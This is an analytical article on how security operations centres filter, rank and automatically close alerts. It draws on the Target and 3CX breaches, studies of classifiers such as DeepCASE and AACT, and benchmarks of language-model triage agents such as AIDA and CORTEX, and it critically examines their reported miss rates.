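In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the events from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves got into the network with a refrigeration contractor's password. On 30 November they installed software to move the stolen data out, and updated it around midnight on 2 and 3 December. Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts each time. Symantec's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

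Stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December, so the security team had about two days after the first FireEye alert to prevent the loss. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but the team had not enabled that feature. According to Target's executives, the company learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December.

The Star Tribune reported that Target's security team in Bangalore received the alerts and notified the team in Minneapolis. Target's spokeswoman said the team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". By this account, the alerts passed triage and the mistake came after escalation. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but nobody has published how many false alerts the team had been getting from FireEye, so the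 case can't establish that alert fatigue was the cause.

3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, mistook a correct detection for a false positive. By March 2023, attackers had hidden malicious code in the company's desktop app. The security vendor SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March, and its product blocked the installers. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, by Ireland's NCSC, also dates the first antivirus detections to 22 March or earlier.

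Customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's forum the same day. As Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action for 7 days*, the company's support team knew about the detections but did nothing for a week. Some customers decided the warnings were false and made exceptions for the app in their security software. These exceptions also suppress later, correct alerts about the app.

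3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reports the explanation he gave The Register. The company uploaded its app to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and got an all-clear. It concluded that SentinelOne was wrong, which Galea said was not unusual for apps of this kind. A second check a few days later gave the same result. Researchers published their findings on 29 March, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

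3CX's reasoning had some basis, because if security products often flag harmless calling apps, one more warning is weak evidence of an attack. But 3CX was wrong to rely on a clean scan, because most antivirus products may fail to recognise a new attack hidden in a genuine program. Repeating the scan added little, since products that had missed the malicious code once were likely to miss it again.

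In both cases people saw a correct alert and judged it wrongly, as one would expect from the cry-wolf effect. But two cases can't show how common such failures are. Both cases are famous because the attacks later came to light, and nobody has counted the similar alerts that teams rightly dismissed or the attacks that remain undiscovered.

### Who will find the suppressed attack?

An analyst who opens 48 alerts per shift from the queue in the worked example will see an attack alert almost every shift. If she checked suppressed alerts at the same speed, she would see one about every 198 shifts, or nearly eleven months of work, and would get almost no practice at recognising attacks.

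Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Assume that each alert gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of attack alerts and of other alerts follow two bell curves of equal width, with the attack curve centred higher. The reviewer escalates every alert above some threshold. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should set the threshold at the impression for which:

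likelihood under the attack curve ÷ likelihood under the other curve = (other alerts ÷ attack alerts) × (cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of a miss)

As attacks become rarer, the right-hand side grows and the best threshold rises, so more attack alerts fall below it. The table assumes that the centres of the curves are four standard deviations apart, which describes a skilled reviewer.

| Alerts under review | Other alerts per attack alert | Attack alerts missed if both errors cost the same | Attack alerts missed if a miss costs 100 times as much |
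|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Queue | 55 | 16% | 2% |
| All 10,000 alerts | 999 | 39% | 8% |
| Suppressed alerts | 9,499 | 61% | 19% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired. She misses more among the suppressed alerts because a suspicious-looking alert there is very likely to be harmless.

Based on the table, hiring hundreds of extra analysts might gain very little, and could even make detection worse if they didn't treat a miss as far more serious than a needless escalation. If analysts treat the two errors as equally serious, 350 of them reading everything would catch about 6 of the 10 attack alerts, while 17 reading only the queue would catch 7 or 8. If they treat a miss as 100 times as serious, reading everything would catch about 9.2, and reading only the queue about 8.9.

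These percentages are illustrations, and real reviewers could do better or worse. People seem to move their threshold less than the formula recommends. If misses and false alarms count equally, the same calculation predicts that someone who misses 7% of targets in an even mix will miss about 53% at a rate of 1%, but Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%. However, the model leaves out fatigue and the tendency to give up early, which could make reviewers miss more. It also assumes that attack alerts are equally easy to recognise in every pile, but the suppressed ones may be harder because the filter has already classified them as harmless.

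A SOC auditing suppressed alerts therefore can't assume its reviewers are as accurate as they would be on the queue. Any attack alert they overlook makes the filter seem better than it is. The SOC can reduce the problem by telling reviewers that a needless escalation does little harm, giving them more than ten minutes per alert, and adding known attack alerts to the ones they review so that attacks are less rare.

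## How alerts are removed before an analyst sees them

In the worked example, a single filter reduces 10,000 alerts to a queue of 500. A real SOC usually uses several mechanisms in sequence, ranging from a list of trusted addresses to a model that estimates how likely each alert is to come from an attack. These mechanisms remove alerts about real attacks in different ways.

### Suppression rules and severity grades

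A suppression rule compares a few fields of an alert, such as the detection rule's name, the user and the network address, with fixed conditions. If the fields match, the software drops or closes the alert. The simplest version is an allowlist, which names accounts, addresses or programs whose alerts the SOC has decided to ignore. Such rules are easy to understand and can remove many alerts. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, one rule against notices of logging failures would have removed 2.6 million alerts.

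A suppression rule hides an attack when the attacker's activity meets the rule's conditions. If an engineer has allowlisted the address of the company's vulnerability scanner, an intruder who takes over the scanner can probe every server unseen. A narrower rule that suppresses only port-scan alerts from the scanner would still let through an alert about the scanner downloading payroll files. But narrow rules take time to write, and Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope.

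A severity cut-off filters alerts by one field, the grade that the detection tool gave them. The SOC might examine only alerts graded "high" or above. The tool often gives the same grade to every alert from a detection rule, so the accounts clerk's holiday login and a thief's use of her password would receive the same grade.

Cut-offs also apply to each alert separately. In *DEEPCASE*, van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues describe a phishing email that leads a victim to download malware. The attack might raise four alerts: a link to a newly registered domain, a download from a site with a self-signed certificate, a compressed program, and regular calls to an outside server. Each has an ordinary explanation, such as a start-up's new website or an application checking for updates. A severity cut-off could discard all four, although together they look like an attack.

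### Merging repeated alerts

Merging usually combines alerts that share a type, machine or user and occur close together. The analyst's verdict on the combined alert then covers all of them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites an argument that grouping can also expose threats that analysts would miss in single alerts, as with the four phishing alerts. Merging causes analysts to miss an attack when its alert is grouped with harmless ones and they judge the whole group harmless.

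Van Ede and colleagues measured the simplest kind of merging, which combines repeats within a fixed time window, on several million events from real organisations:

| Window | Reduction in analysts' workload | Events rated below their true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 49.8% | 0.79% |
| 30 minutes | 58.9% | 0.97% |
| 60 minutes | 66.8% | 1.11% |
| 1 day | 87.8% | 1.34% |

Lengthening the window from an hour to a day removes well over half of the remaining work and raises the error rate by only about a fifth. But an error rate of 1.34% of events is high for this data set, in which analysts had confirmed only 0.43% of events as attacks.

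Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, in *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, tested an even simpler method at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. Analysts there either close an alert or "promote" it as a possible threat, and promoted alerts tend to arrive in bursts on the same subject. So the researchers simulated a system in which analysts label every second alert on a subject and the system copies each label to the next alert. This halved the analysts' work and still caught 97.18% of the promoted alerts.

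That result makes the copying look more accurate than it was, because the total of 610,757 alerts includes the half that analysts labelled by hand, which count as correct by definition. All 883 misses must therefore come from the other half. If that half contained about half of the 31,349 promoted alerts, copying missed about 5.6% of the promoted alerts in it.

Most of the isolated promoted alerts were alone in their group, so they had no neighbours to copy from. Having analysts inspect every group of one raised the share caught to 98.38% and reduced the saving only from 50% to 48.4%. Like most studies in this field, the study assumes that the analysts' labels are right.

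### Risk scores that accumulate

Risk-based alerting assigns points to suspicious behaviour, adds them up for each user or machine, and shows analysts an alert only when the total crosses a threshold. For example, a SOC might give the clerk's 03:10 login 20 points, a new mail-forwarding rule 30 and a large download of payroll files 60, with a threshold of 100. No analyst sees the login or the forwarding rule when it happens. After the download, the total is 110, and the analyst gets one alert that lists all three events.

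The example also shows that an alert can come late, because the payroll files are already leaving when it appears. An intruder can stay below the threshold by spreading activity across several accounts or waiting for old points to expire. Ndichu and colleagues found product documentation that reports large reductions in alert volume, but little peer-reviewed evaluation of commercial systems.

Many risk scores also include how important a machine is and what privileges a user has. An organisation can't supply this information if it can't see which devices are on its network. This lack of visibility was the most common complaint in the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues.

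### Learned classifiers

A classifier scores each alert using information such as its type, the time, how often similar alerts occur and what analysts did with them. The software then suppresses alerts that score below a threshold. Most of these filters learn from past triage decisions. According to Ndichu and colleagues, ensembles of decision trees perform about as well as deep neural networks unless the data include sequences or networks of related events. Anomaly detectors identify unusual alerts, so they can work without labels, but they can't distinguish a new kind of attack from a new kind of harmless activity.

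The survey by Ndichu and colleagues states the classifier's aim in terms of two quantities defined earlier:

minimise the miss rate, P(suppress | attack alert), while keeping the suppression rate, P(suppress), at or above a target

In practice, the SOC also sets a maximum miss rate, and the filter has to satisfy both conditions. The survey describes a limit below 2% as typical of production systems, but it cites only one study for this, and some of the survey's authors co-wrote it. The filter in the worked example has a miss rate of 10% and would exceed that limit. In the same SOC, a filter with a 2% miss rate would suppress one attack alert every five days.

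A classifier misses an attack when the alert resembles ones that analysts have closed. The attacker may have copied normal behaviour, or the analysts may have been closing alerts for real attacks by mistake. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the error can be final.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose a classifier gives the probability *p* that an alert comes from an attack. Reviewing the alert costs *r*. Suppressing it costs nothing if it is harmless, but *M* if it is an attack alert, so the average cost of suppression is *p* × *M*. If reviewers always recognise an attack, suppression is cheaper when:

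*p* × *M* < *r*, or *p* < *r* ÷ *M*

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different threshold:

false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

The difference arises because they penalise a review only if the alert turns out to be harmless. With their illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the threshold is 0.0909, compared with 0.1 under the simpler rule. The gap becomes negligible when the penalty for a miss is thousands of times the penalty for a review.

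If ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10 and a missed attack costs $1 million, the threshold for review is 1 in 100,000. In the worked example, one in 9,500 suppressed alerts is an attack alert, more than ten times the threshold. Reviewing all 9,500 would cost $95,000 a day and would save $1 million if the reviewer recognised the attack. Some of these alerts may fall below the threshold, but on average they are worth reviewing.

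If reviewers overlook 19% of attack alerts, as in an earlier illustration, a review is worth less and the threshold rises slightly, to 1 in 81,000.

The $1 million figure matters much more. An intrusion can raise many alerts, and a team that misses one may catch the next. The database intrusion at the supercomputing centre raised 1,101 alerts. Dividing $1 million equally among them gives about $900 per alert and a threshold of roughly 1 in 90. But equal division makes sense only if the filter suppresses alerts more or less independently, and a filter that gives a thousand similar alerts the same score will probably suppress them all.

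The probabilities are no more certain. The 1-in-100,000 threshold requires a classifier whose very small probabilities are accurate, and the SOC can't check this with ordinary data. A batch of 100,000 alerts at that probability would contain one attack alert on average, and more than a third of such batches would contain none. Reviewing one batch would take over 2,000 eight-hour shifts, so a model could be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing.

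Chowdhury and Tanvir use a cost-based threshold of 0.0909 and add a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below it. But they define high uncertainty as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, as if one-half were the boundary. Every such alert is already well above their threshold, so the rule never has any effect.

### Why capacity usually decides

The cost rule assumes that the SOC can carry out another review whenever one is worthwhile, but the number of analysts on any given day is fixed. If they can review only 500 alerts, the best the SOC can do is rank the alerts by probability and open the top 500. The alert ranked 501st goes unexamined whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

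Suppose the clerk's login ranks 450th on Monday. If the same login came on Tuesday, when attackers were scanning the internet for a new software flaw, 200 of the extra alerts might rank above it. It would then rank 650th and nobody would open it, although it was no less likely to be an attack. Triage therefore depends on the volume of alerts. The cost rule affects the decision only on days when fewer than 500 alerts exceed its threshold.

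A fixed cut-off also implies a limit on how much a missed attack costs. If a review costs $10 and the 500th alert has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being an attack, stopping there follows the cost rule only if a miss costs no more than $10,000. A manager who believes the $1 million figure should want more capacity, because the next $10 review would prevent an expected loss of about $1,000.

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) treats triage as a selection problem in which capacity is limited and some errors matter more than others. The study uses 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled in production. The test alerts had only 503 distinct patterns of measurements, so Ghifiardi mainly ranked clusters of similar alerts. A model can't rank one alert above another if their measurements are identical. If one pattern covers 2,000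 alerts and the cut-off falls in the middle of them, which ones an analyst opens depends on chance or arrival time.

A poor ranking can remove more attack-related alerts than random selection would. *CT0* (2026) tests a security model on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks, combined into 47,064 groups. When a quarter of the groups in each hour could be reviewed, the model kept 6.0% of those linked to attacks, while ranking groups by the number of alerts in them kept 42.4%. A random selection would have kept about 25%, so the model must have systematically ranked attacks near the bottom. Its input was little more than the name of the detection rule and a rough count, and the 1.59 million alerts contained just 181 distinct descriptions. Ranking by count may work less well in a real SOC, where a misconfigured server can produce more alerts than an intruder.

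### DeepCASE: labelling clusters

DeepCASE, a prototype by van Ede and colleagues, tries to judge alerts in context. For each new security event, which corresponds roughly to an alert here, it takes up to ten earlier events from the same device within the past day. A neural network learns to predict the new event from the earlier ones, weighting each by how much it helps the prediction. In the phishing example, the download of a compressed program might receive a large weight when the next event is a call to an outside server.

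The software puts events with similar weighted histories into clusters of at least five. An analyst examines a sample of ten sequences from each cluster. If the analyst gives them all the same verdict, the software applies it to the whole cluster and to later events that match. If the verdicts differ, the analyst has to inspect the entire cluster. Events that the network can't predict with enough confidence, or that fit no cluster, also go to an analyst.

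The data came from the security company Lastline and covered 10.5 million events from 388,000 devices in 20 organisations over five months. The researchers used the first month to build the clusters and the rest to test them. In the test period, DeepCASE handled 86.72% of events automatically and reduced the total workload by 90.53%. At those rates, people would still have had to inspect roughly 670,000 events over four months, or about 280 a day for each organisation.

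DeepCASE underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases according to the paper's abstract, but less than 0.01% according to its results table. Both figures are shares of all the events that DeepCASE classified, so they resemble an elusion rate more than a miss rate. If 0.43% of those events were attacks, as in the full data set, DeepCASE could have underestimated up to 2.3% of attacks based on the table's figure, or 0.23% based on the abstract's. Even 2.3% would be a good result, but it is far less striking than the figure in the abstract. DeepCASE gave about 8.5% of events the wrong risk level, and nearly all of these errors were overestimates.

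The labels came from an existing triage system and human operators. The system had picked out 2.7 million events as likely parts of attacks, and the operators confirmed 45,100 of them. Another 7.8 million events were labelled "info", meaning unrelated to a security risk. If the triage system had missed an attack among those, DeepCASE's suppression of it would count as correct in the evaluation.

The researchers simulated the labelling of clusters with the recorded labels, so no analyst did it in this evaluation either. About 14% of the first month's clusters contained events of different risk levels, and those clusters held a third of all clustered events. A sample of ten events can easily miss such a mixture. If 10 of the 1,000 events in a cluster come from an attack, the sample will contain none of them about 90% of the time. The analyst would then mark the cluster as harmless, and DeepCASE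 would suppress similar attacks in future.

### AACT: copying analysts' decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a filter that has run in a working SOC belonging to Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. Two of the three authors work there.

AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. For the clerk's login, it would look up how often analysts had investigated "unfamiliar sign-in" alerts at her company and at all of Sophos's customers over the past day, week and month. It would also check how analysts handled other recent alerts involving her account or the same address, and how long ago this kind of alert last appeared. A model made of many decision trees turns these figures into a score. If the score is below the threshold, the software closes the alert before it reaches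 the queue.

The history is useful because analysts often know things about a customer that no log contains. But if they have closed dozens of sign-in alerts from staff on holiday, the alert about a thief using the clerk's password will also get a low score. When an alert type is new to a customer, AACT records its past investigation rate as zero, the same value as for a type that analysts always closed. The model can distinguish these cases only by other measurements, such as the time since the last similar alert.

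Turcotte and colleagues first tested AACT on six months of Sophos data. They removed the alerts that an earlier version had closed, which left 474,034. Analysts had investigated 34% of these. That share is far above the 0.1% base rate in the worked example, partly because other software had already merged and filtered the alerts, and partly because an investigated alert may not come from a real attack. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model missed about 22% of the investigated alerts. With a more cautious threshold, it could remove 34% of all alerts and miss 1.5% of the investigated ones.

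In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, the system sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. An alert in the sample counted as a false negative if an analyst chose to investigate it. The labels are decisions analysts made in their normal work, so they include any mistakes the analysts tend to make.

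The number of alerts AACT wrongly closed depends on what the 1.36% is a share of. If it is a share of the closed alerts, the number is about 26,000. If it is a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, which is what "false-negative rate" normally means, the number is closer to 6,000, assuming that analysts investigated 34% of the alerts they received. Neither figure measures how many of the wrongly closed alerts were true attacks.

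Turcotte and colleagues also compared AACT with DeepCASE on public data from simulated networks. They assumed that an analyst would label each alert correctly within 1 to 16 minutes, a range based on triage times at Sophos. AACT missed 9.03% of the attack-labelled alerts. DeepCASE missed 33.03%, but this figure includes alerts it declined to score, which it is designed to send to an analyst. Without those alerts, DeepCASE missed 6.8%, a lower rate than AACT's. A much simpler method, which ranked alert types by how often they had been malicious, missed 12.44% while removing as many alerts as AACT. Most of AACT's performance on these data therefore seems to come from knowing the record of each alert type.

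### How much evidence comes from working SOCs

Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies by where their evidence came from. Only nine reached the top grade, which requires real SOC data or operational use. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or realistic simulations, and 13 relied on weaker evidence.

| Subject | Studies | Top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 11 | 5 |
| Ranking alerts | 26 | 2 |
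| Linking related alerts | 30 | 0 |
| Language models and other generative AI | 20 | 2 |

Three of the five top-grade studies on filtering, which looks like the best-supported subject, share authors with the survey. Of the other two, the study by Yang and colleagues didn't test a learned filter. DeepCASE is therefore the only top-grade test of a learned filter by other researchers, and its evaluation simulated the analysts' part. AACT would strengthen the evidence, but it was found too late to be included in the survey's grading.

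Only one of the 87 studies tested a method in more than one environment, and it too was by the team that wrote the survey. A filter can learn facts that hold only at one site, such as the address of a harmless scanner. The survey also found very few published failures, so the poor result in *CT0* is unusually useful. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating the reported results as upper bounds.

### When last year's filter meets this year's network

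A filter that once worked can begin to hide alerts about real attacks without any change to its code. Suppose a company uses an allowlist to suppress alerts about its vulnerability scanner, then retires the scanner and gives its address to an employee's laptop. The allowlist still contains the address, so it now hides every alert about the laptop. Engineers call this drift. An expiry date like the one on Microsoft Sentinel's automation rules helps, but a permanent rule needs someone to check whether the reason for it still holds.

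Learned filters also become outdated. A classifier trained before employees used coding agents may treat any program that reads stored passwords as suspicious, so the queue fills up once employees start using the agents. Retraining on a year of closed agent alerts would fix this, but the new model might also close an alert about a thief reading the same passwords.

Turcotte and colleagues designed AACT to need less retraining. It learns that analysts have recently been closing alerts about a particular address, not that the address is harmless, and this information updates within minutes. However, once the software closes nearly all alerts of one type, its recent history for that type depends on the few that the sample sends to analysts. DeepCASE passes unfamiliar sequences to people, which protects against obviously new behaviour. This helps less when a familiar sequence takes on a new meaning,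 because the sequence still matches its old harmless cluster.

Automatic drift detectors monitor the statistics of a model's output and trigger retraining when those statistics change. They can detect a thousand unusual alerts, but a single suppressed attack alert barely affects the statistics. To find out whether the miss rate has risen, the SOC needs new labels, but most of those it has are for alerts that its analysts reviewed.

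Researchers can avoid hiding drift in their tests by keeping the data in time order, as the evaluations of DeepCASE and AACT did. If a model trains on alerts from after the test period, its training data already reflects how the environment changed, and its results will look too good. But DeepCASE's test covered only the four months after its training data, and AACT's live results cover six months, during which the developers could retrain it. Neither evaluation shows what a filter would miss if a SOC ran it for a year without updating it.

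Attackers can also cause drift deliberately. An intruder could repeatedly trigger an alert with harmless activity until analysts closed it by habit and the filter learned to do the same. The real attack would then trigger the same type of alert, which would by then have a long record of being harmless. Ndichu and colleagues warn that feeding triage decisions back into filters can create blind spots that an attacker controls, and they found that researchers rarely test filters against attackers who adapt.

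## Language-model agents that investigate and close alerts

The filters described so far judge an alert by its own fields, by the events around it or by what analysts did with similar alerts. A language-model agent can also search for more evidence. It is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses a search, reads the result and decides whether to search again, close the alert or escalate it.

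### One alert, step by step

Suppose an agent receives the alert about the accounts clerk's 03:10 login. The model receives the alert as text, with descriptions of the tools it may use, such as a search of the SIEM, a reputation check for network addresses and a lookup of account records. It first requests the clerk's other activity that night. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows that her phone fetched mail from an address in Leeds at 02:55. The model then requests everything the foreign session did after 03:10, and the search shows that the session created a mail-forwarding rule. The agent escalates the alert and writes that the clerk can't have been in both places and that someone has probably stolen her password.

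If the searches had shown her company laptop on a hotel network and nothing unusual afterwards, the agent would probably have closed the alert as a benign trigger and written a reason for that too. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the company's agent gives each alert a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation, and analysts can see the steps of the investigation.

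The case for such agents is that they can investigate every alert to some extent, including those ranked below the top 500. AIDA, a research system described below, took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At that price, investigating the hypothetical SOC's 10,000 daily alerts would cost about $1,100 a day, compared with $100,000 for analysts at the $10 per review assumed earlier.

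An alert closed by an agent is still a suppressed alert if nobody reads it. The agent's investigation may lower the miss rate, but the SOC knows no more about its misses than it did with a simpler filter. An agent described as investigating "every alert" may also still skip some. Microsoft's triage agent skips alerts that are already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to disable any tuning rules that resolve alerts they want the agent to handle.

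### Five ways of investigating, all with many misses

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai and colleagues measured how often agents close alerts they should escalate. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs from a staged attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent starts with one alert and must find any other evidence itself, using four search functions and a lookup of machine names, before closing or escalating the alert. The researchers labelled an alert as attack-related if it matched an event the logs' creators had marked as part of the attack, and hid these labels from the agents.

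The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, from four days of logs. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. They ran each one once on every alert, using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Approach | How it works | Attack-related alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
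| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack-related alerts, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most and processed more than six times as much text. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine were calculated from the published totals.

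Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or used the wrong field name, such as "src_ip" when the log uses "sourceAddress". ReAct closed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when all its searches came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

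Across the five approaches, agents closed alerts in 1,148 investigations without retrieving any records. Of these closures, 937 were correct and 211 (18.4%) were misses. Attack-related alerts make up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing an alert after empty searches was about as risky as closing one at random. This practice still looks harmless in ordinary use because most alerts are benign, so most of the closures are correct.

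Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors were needless escalations, which rose from 8 alerts to 65. In 74 of the 95 changed decisions, the model had retrieved no new record during the review, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already seen. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong, and its errors were more dangerous. It would have escalated 121 attack-related alerts before the review, but escalated only 67 afterwards.

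Four of the five agent approaches retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may review a closed alert again.

The five approaches often missed different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 attack-related alerts were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever at least one approach did would have caught the other 199, but it would also have escalated 143 alerts needlessly. Disagreement between models may therefore help SOCs choose which closed alerts to audit.

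GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the researchers didn't run the five approaches on newer models, which may miss fewer attacks.

### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components, which write to a shared ledger that they can add to but can't alter:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
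2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records whether it succeeded, came back empty or failed.
3. The Strategist commits itself to a proposed verdict and cites the records that support it.
4. The Adversary, another language-model agent, receives the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
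5. The Judge, also a language-model agent, closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches to fill a specific gap. It must decide by the end of the third round.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can close an alert only with a positive explanation of why the activity is benign or after a search thorough enough to justify closure. An empty result alone doesn't meet that standard.

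In one example, a user had logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack, because the logins came too fast for a person. The Adversary objected that all seven came from the same internal address, that none had failed, and that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack-related ones (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), and the published precision implies that about 12 of those escalations were needless. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

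The cross-examination can't explain the low miss rate, because the Judge never overruled the Strategist to escalate an attack-related alert. All 31 times it overruled the Strategist, it stopped a needless escalation. In a smaller test, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attack-related alerts. Adding the other components reduced needless escalations from five to one but required processing more than five times as much text.

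The improvement must therefore come mostly from the Strategist's investigation. On its own, the Strategist works much like ReAct, which missed half the attack-related alerts, so its instructions may explain much of the improvement. The Strategist is told that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly, and that the text of a scanning alert may be the only sign of an attack. This is sensible advice for any SOC, but it also describes the attacks that dominate the benchmark. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

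### Would AIDA do as well in a working SOC?

Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from someone probing a web server for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress, a website-building program. Two detection rules for web-server errors also produced 220 of the 225, and neither produced any benign alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all others would have missed five attack-related alerts and escalated no benign ones, fewer of each than AIDA.

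Nobody could have written such a filter without seeing the labels, and on a real network, broken links set off the same rules. But the comparison shows that a high score on this benchmark doesn't require much investigation. The same problem arose with AACT, where a simple record of each alert type did nearly as well as the learned model.

Probing a web server is also only an attempt. The two alerts about privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers, are closer to attack alerts as defined here. AIDA caught one of them and missed all three alerts about service scanning. There are too few of these alerts to estimate a miss rate, so a SOC can learn almost nothing from the 3.1% about the later and more damaging stages of an attack.

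The base rate also matters. In the benchmark, 18% of alerts are attack-related, compared with 0.1% in the worked example. AIDA needlessly escalated about 12 of 1,022 benign alerts, or 1.2%. The right-hand column below applies AIDA's error rates to the hypothetical SOC, so its figures are calculated rather than measured.

| | ALERT-BENCH | Hypothetical SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 225 of 1,247 | 10 of 10,000 |
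| Attack alerts escalated | 218 | 9.7 |
| Needless escalations | 12 | about 117 |
| Queue | 230 | about 127 |
| Queue precision | 95% | about 8% |

AIDA's 8% precision is still more than four times that of the filter in the worked example, and its queue is a quarter as long. AIDA would suppress an attack alert about once every three days, compared with once a day for the example filter.

This estimate assumes that the SOC's benign alerts are as easy to recognise as those in the benchmark, where nearly all are successful mail logins, encrypted connections, generic notices and antivirus updates. Benign triggers such as a travelling clerk or a coding agent that reads stored passwords look much more like attacks. If AIDA escalated five times as many benign alerts, the queue would grow to about 600 alerts and its precision would fall to 1.6%, slightly worse than the example filter's.

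The researchers also tested AIDA on a second scenario, with 337 alerts and more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of the 20 attack-related alerts (about 6% of the total), AIDA caught 19. It also made two needless escalations. This is encouraging, but with so few attack-related alerts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, and both scenarios come from the same family of datasets.

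Results also depend on the model. AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1, but it missed about 91% of attack-related alerts with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B. A SOC that changes its agent's model would therefore need to retest the agent.

### CORTEX

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) describe CORTEX, another system that splits triage among several agents. Four of the seven authors work for the security vendor Fluency Security. An orchestrator manages the process, and a second agent assigns the alert to one or more workflows, such as "cloud login" or "PowerShell" (a Windows tool for running commands). Agents for each workflow then collect evidence, and a final agent combines their findings. If any workflow calls for escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

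The workflows rely heavily on fixed conditions. For an Office 365 login, the agent escalates only if the risk score is above 1,000 and the account has other recent high-risk activity. For a PowerShell command, it escalates only if the code is malicious and the user is an administrator. If the clerk's laptop ran malicious code but she had no administrator rights, that workflow would mark the alert as needing no action. These conditions act as suppression rules, like those in the last section, but they are in the agent's instructions, where a SOC may be less likely to look for them.

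In a test on investigations from working SOCs, with the recorded outcomes as the correct answers, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. F1 combines precision with the share of such alerts caught, and 1 is perfect. A single agent with the same tools scored 0.66. CORTEX took 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and processed almost six times as much text.

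Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. They describe calculating it on the alerts that CORTEX judged to need no action, where an error is a missed threat, whereas the term normally means the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates. If so, about one in seven of the alerts that CORTEX closed should have been escalated. They list recall among their measures but don't report it, so the share of real threats that CORTEX missed is unknown.

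Some published results rest on even weaker evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a triage agent that scored perfectly on a test of six invented alerts. A set of fixed rules caught 75% of the attacks in the same test, a difference of one alert.

### Agents in working SOCs

Suppliers more readily publish how many alerts their agents investigate than what share of alerts no person sees. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's claim that its agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts. The agent can help close alerts, but the total doesn't show how many it closed without a person's involvement.

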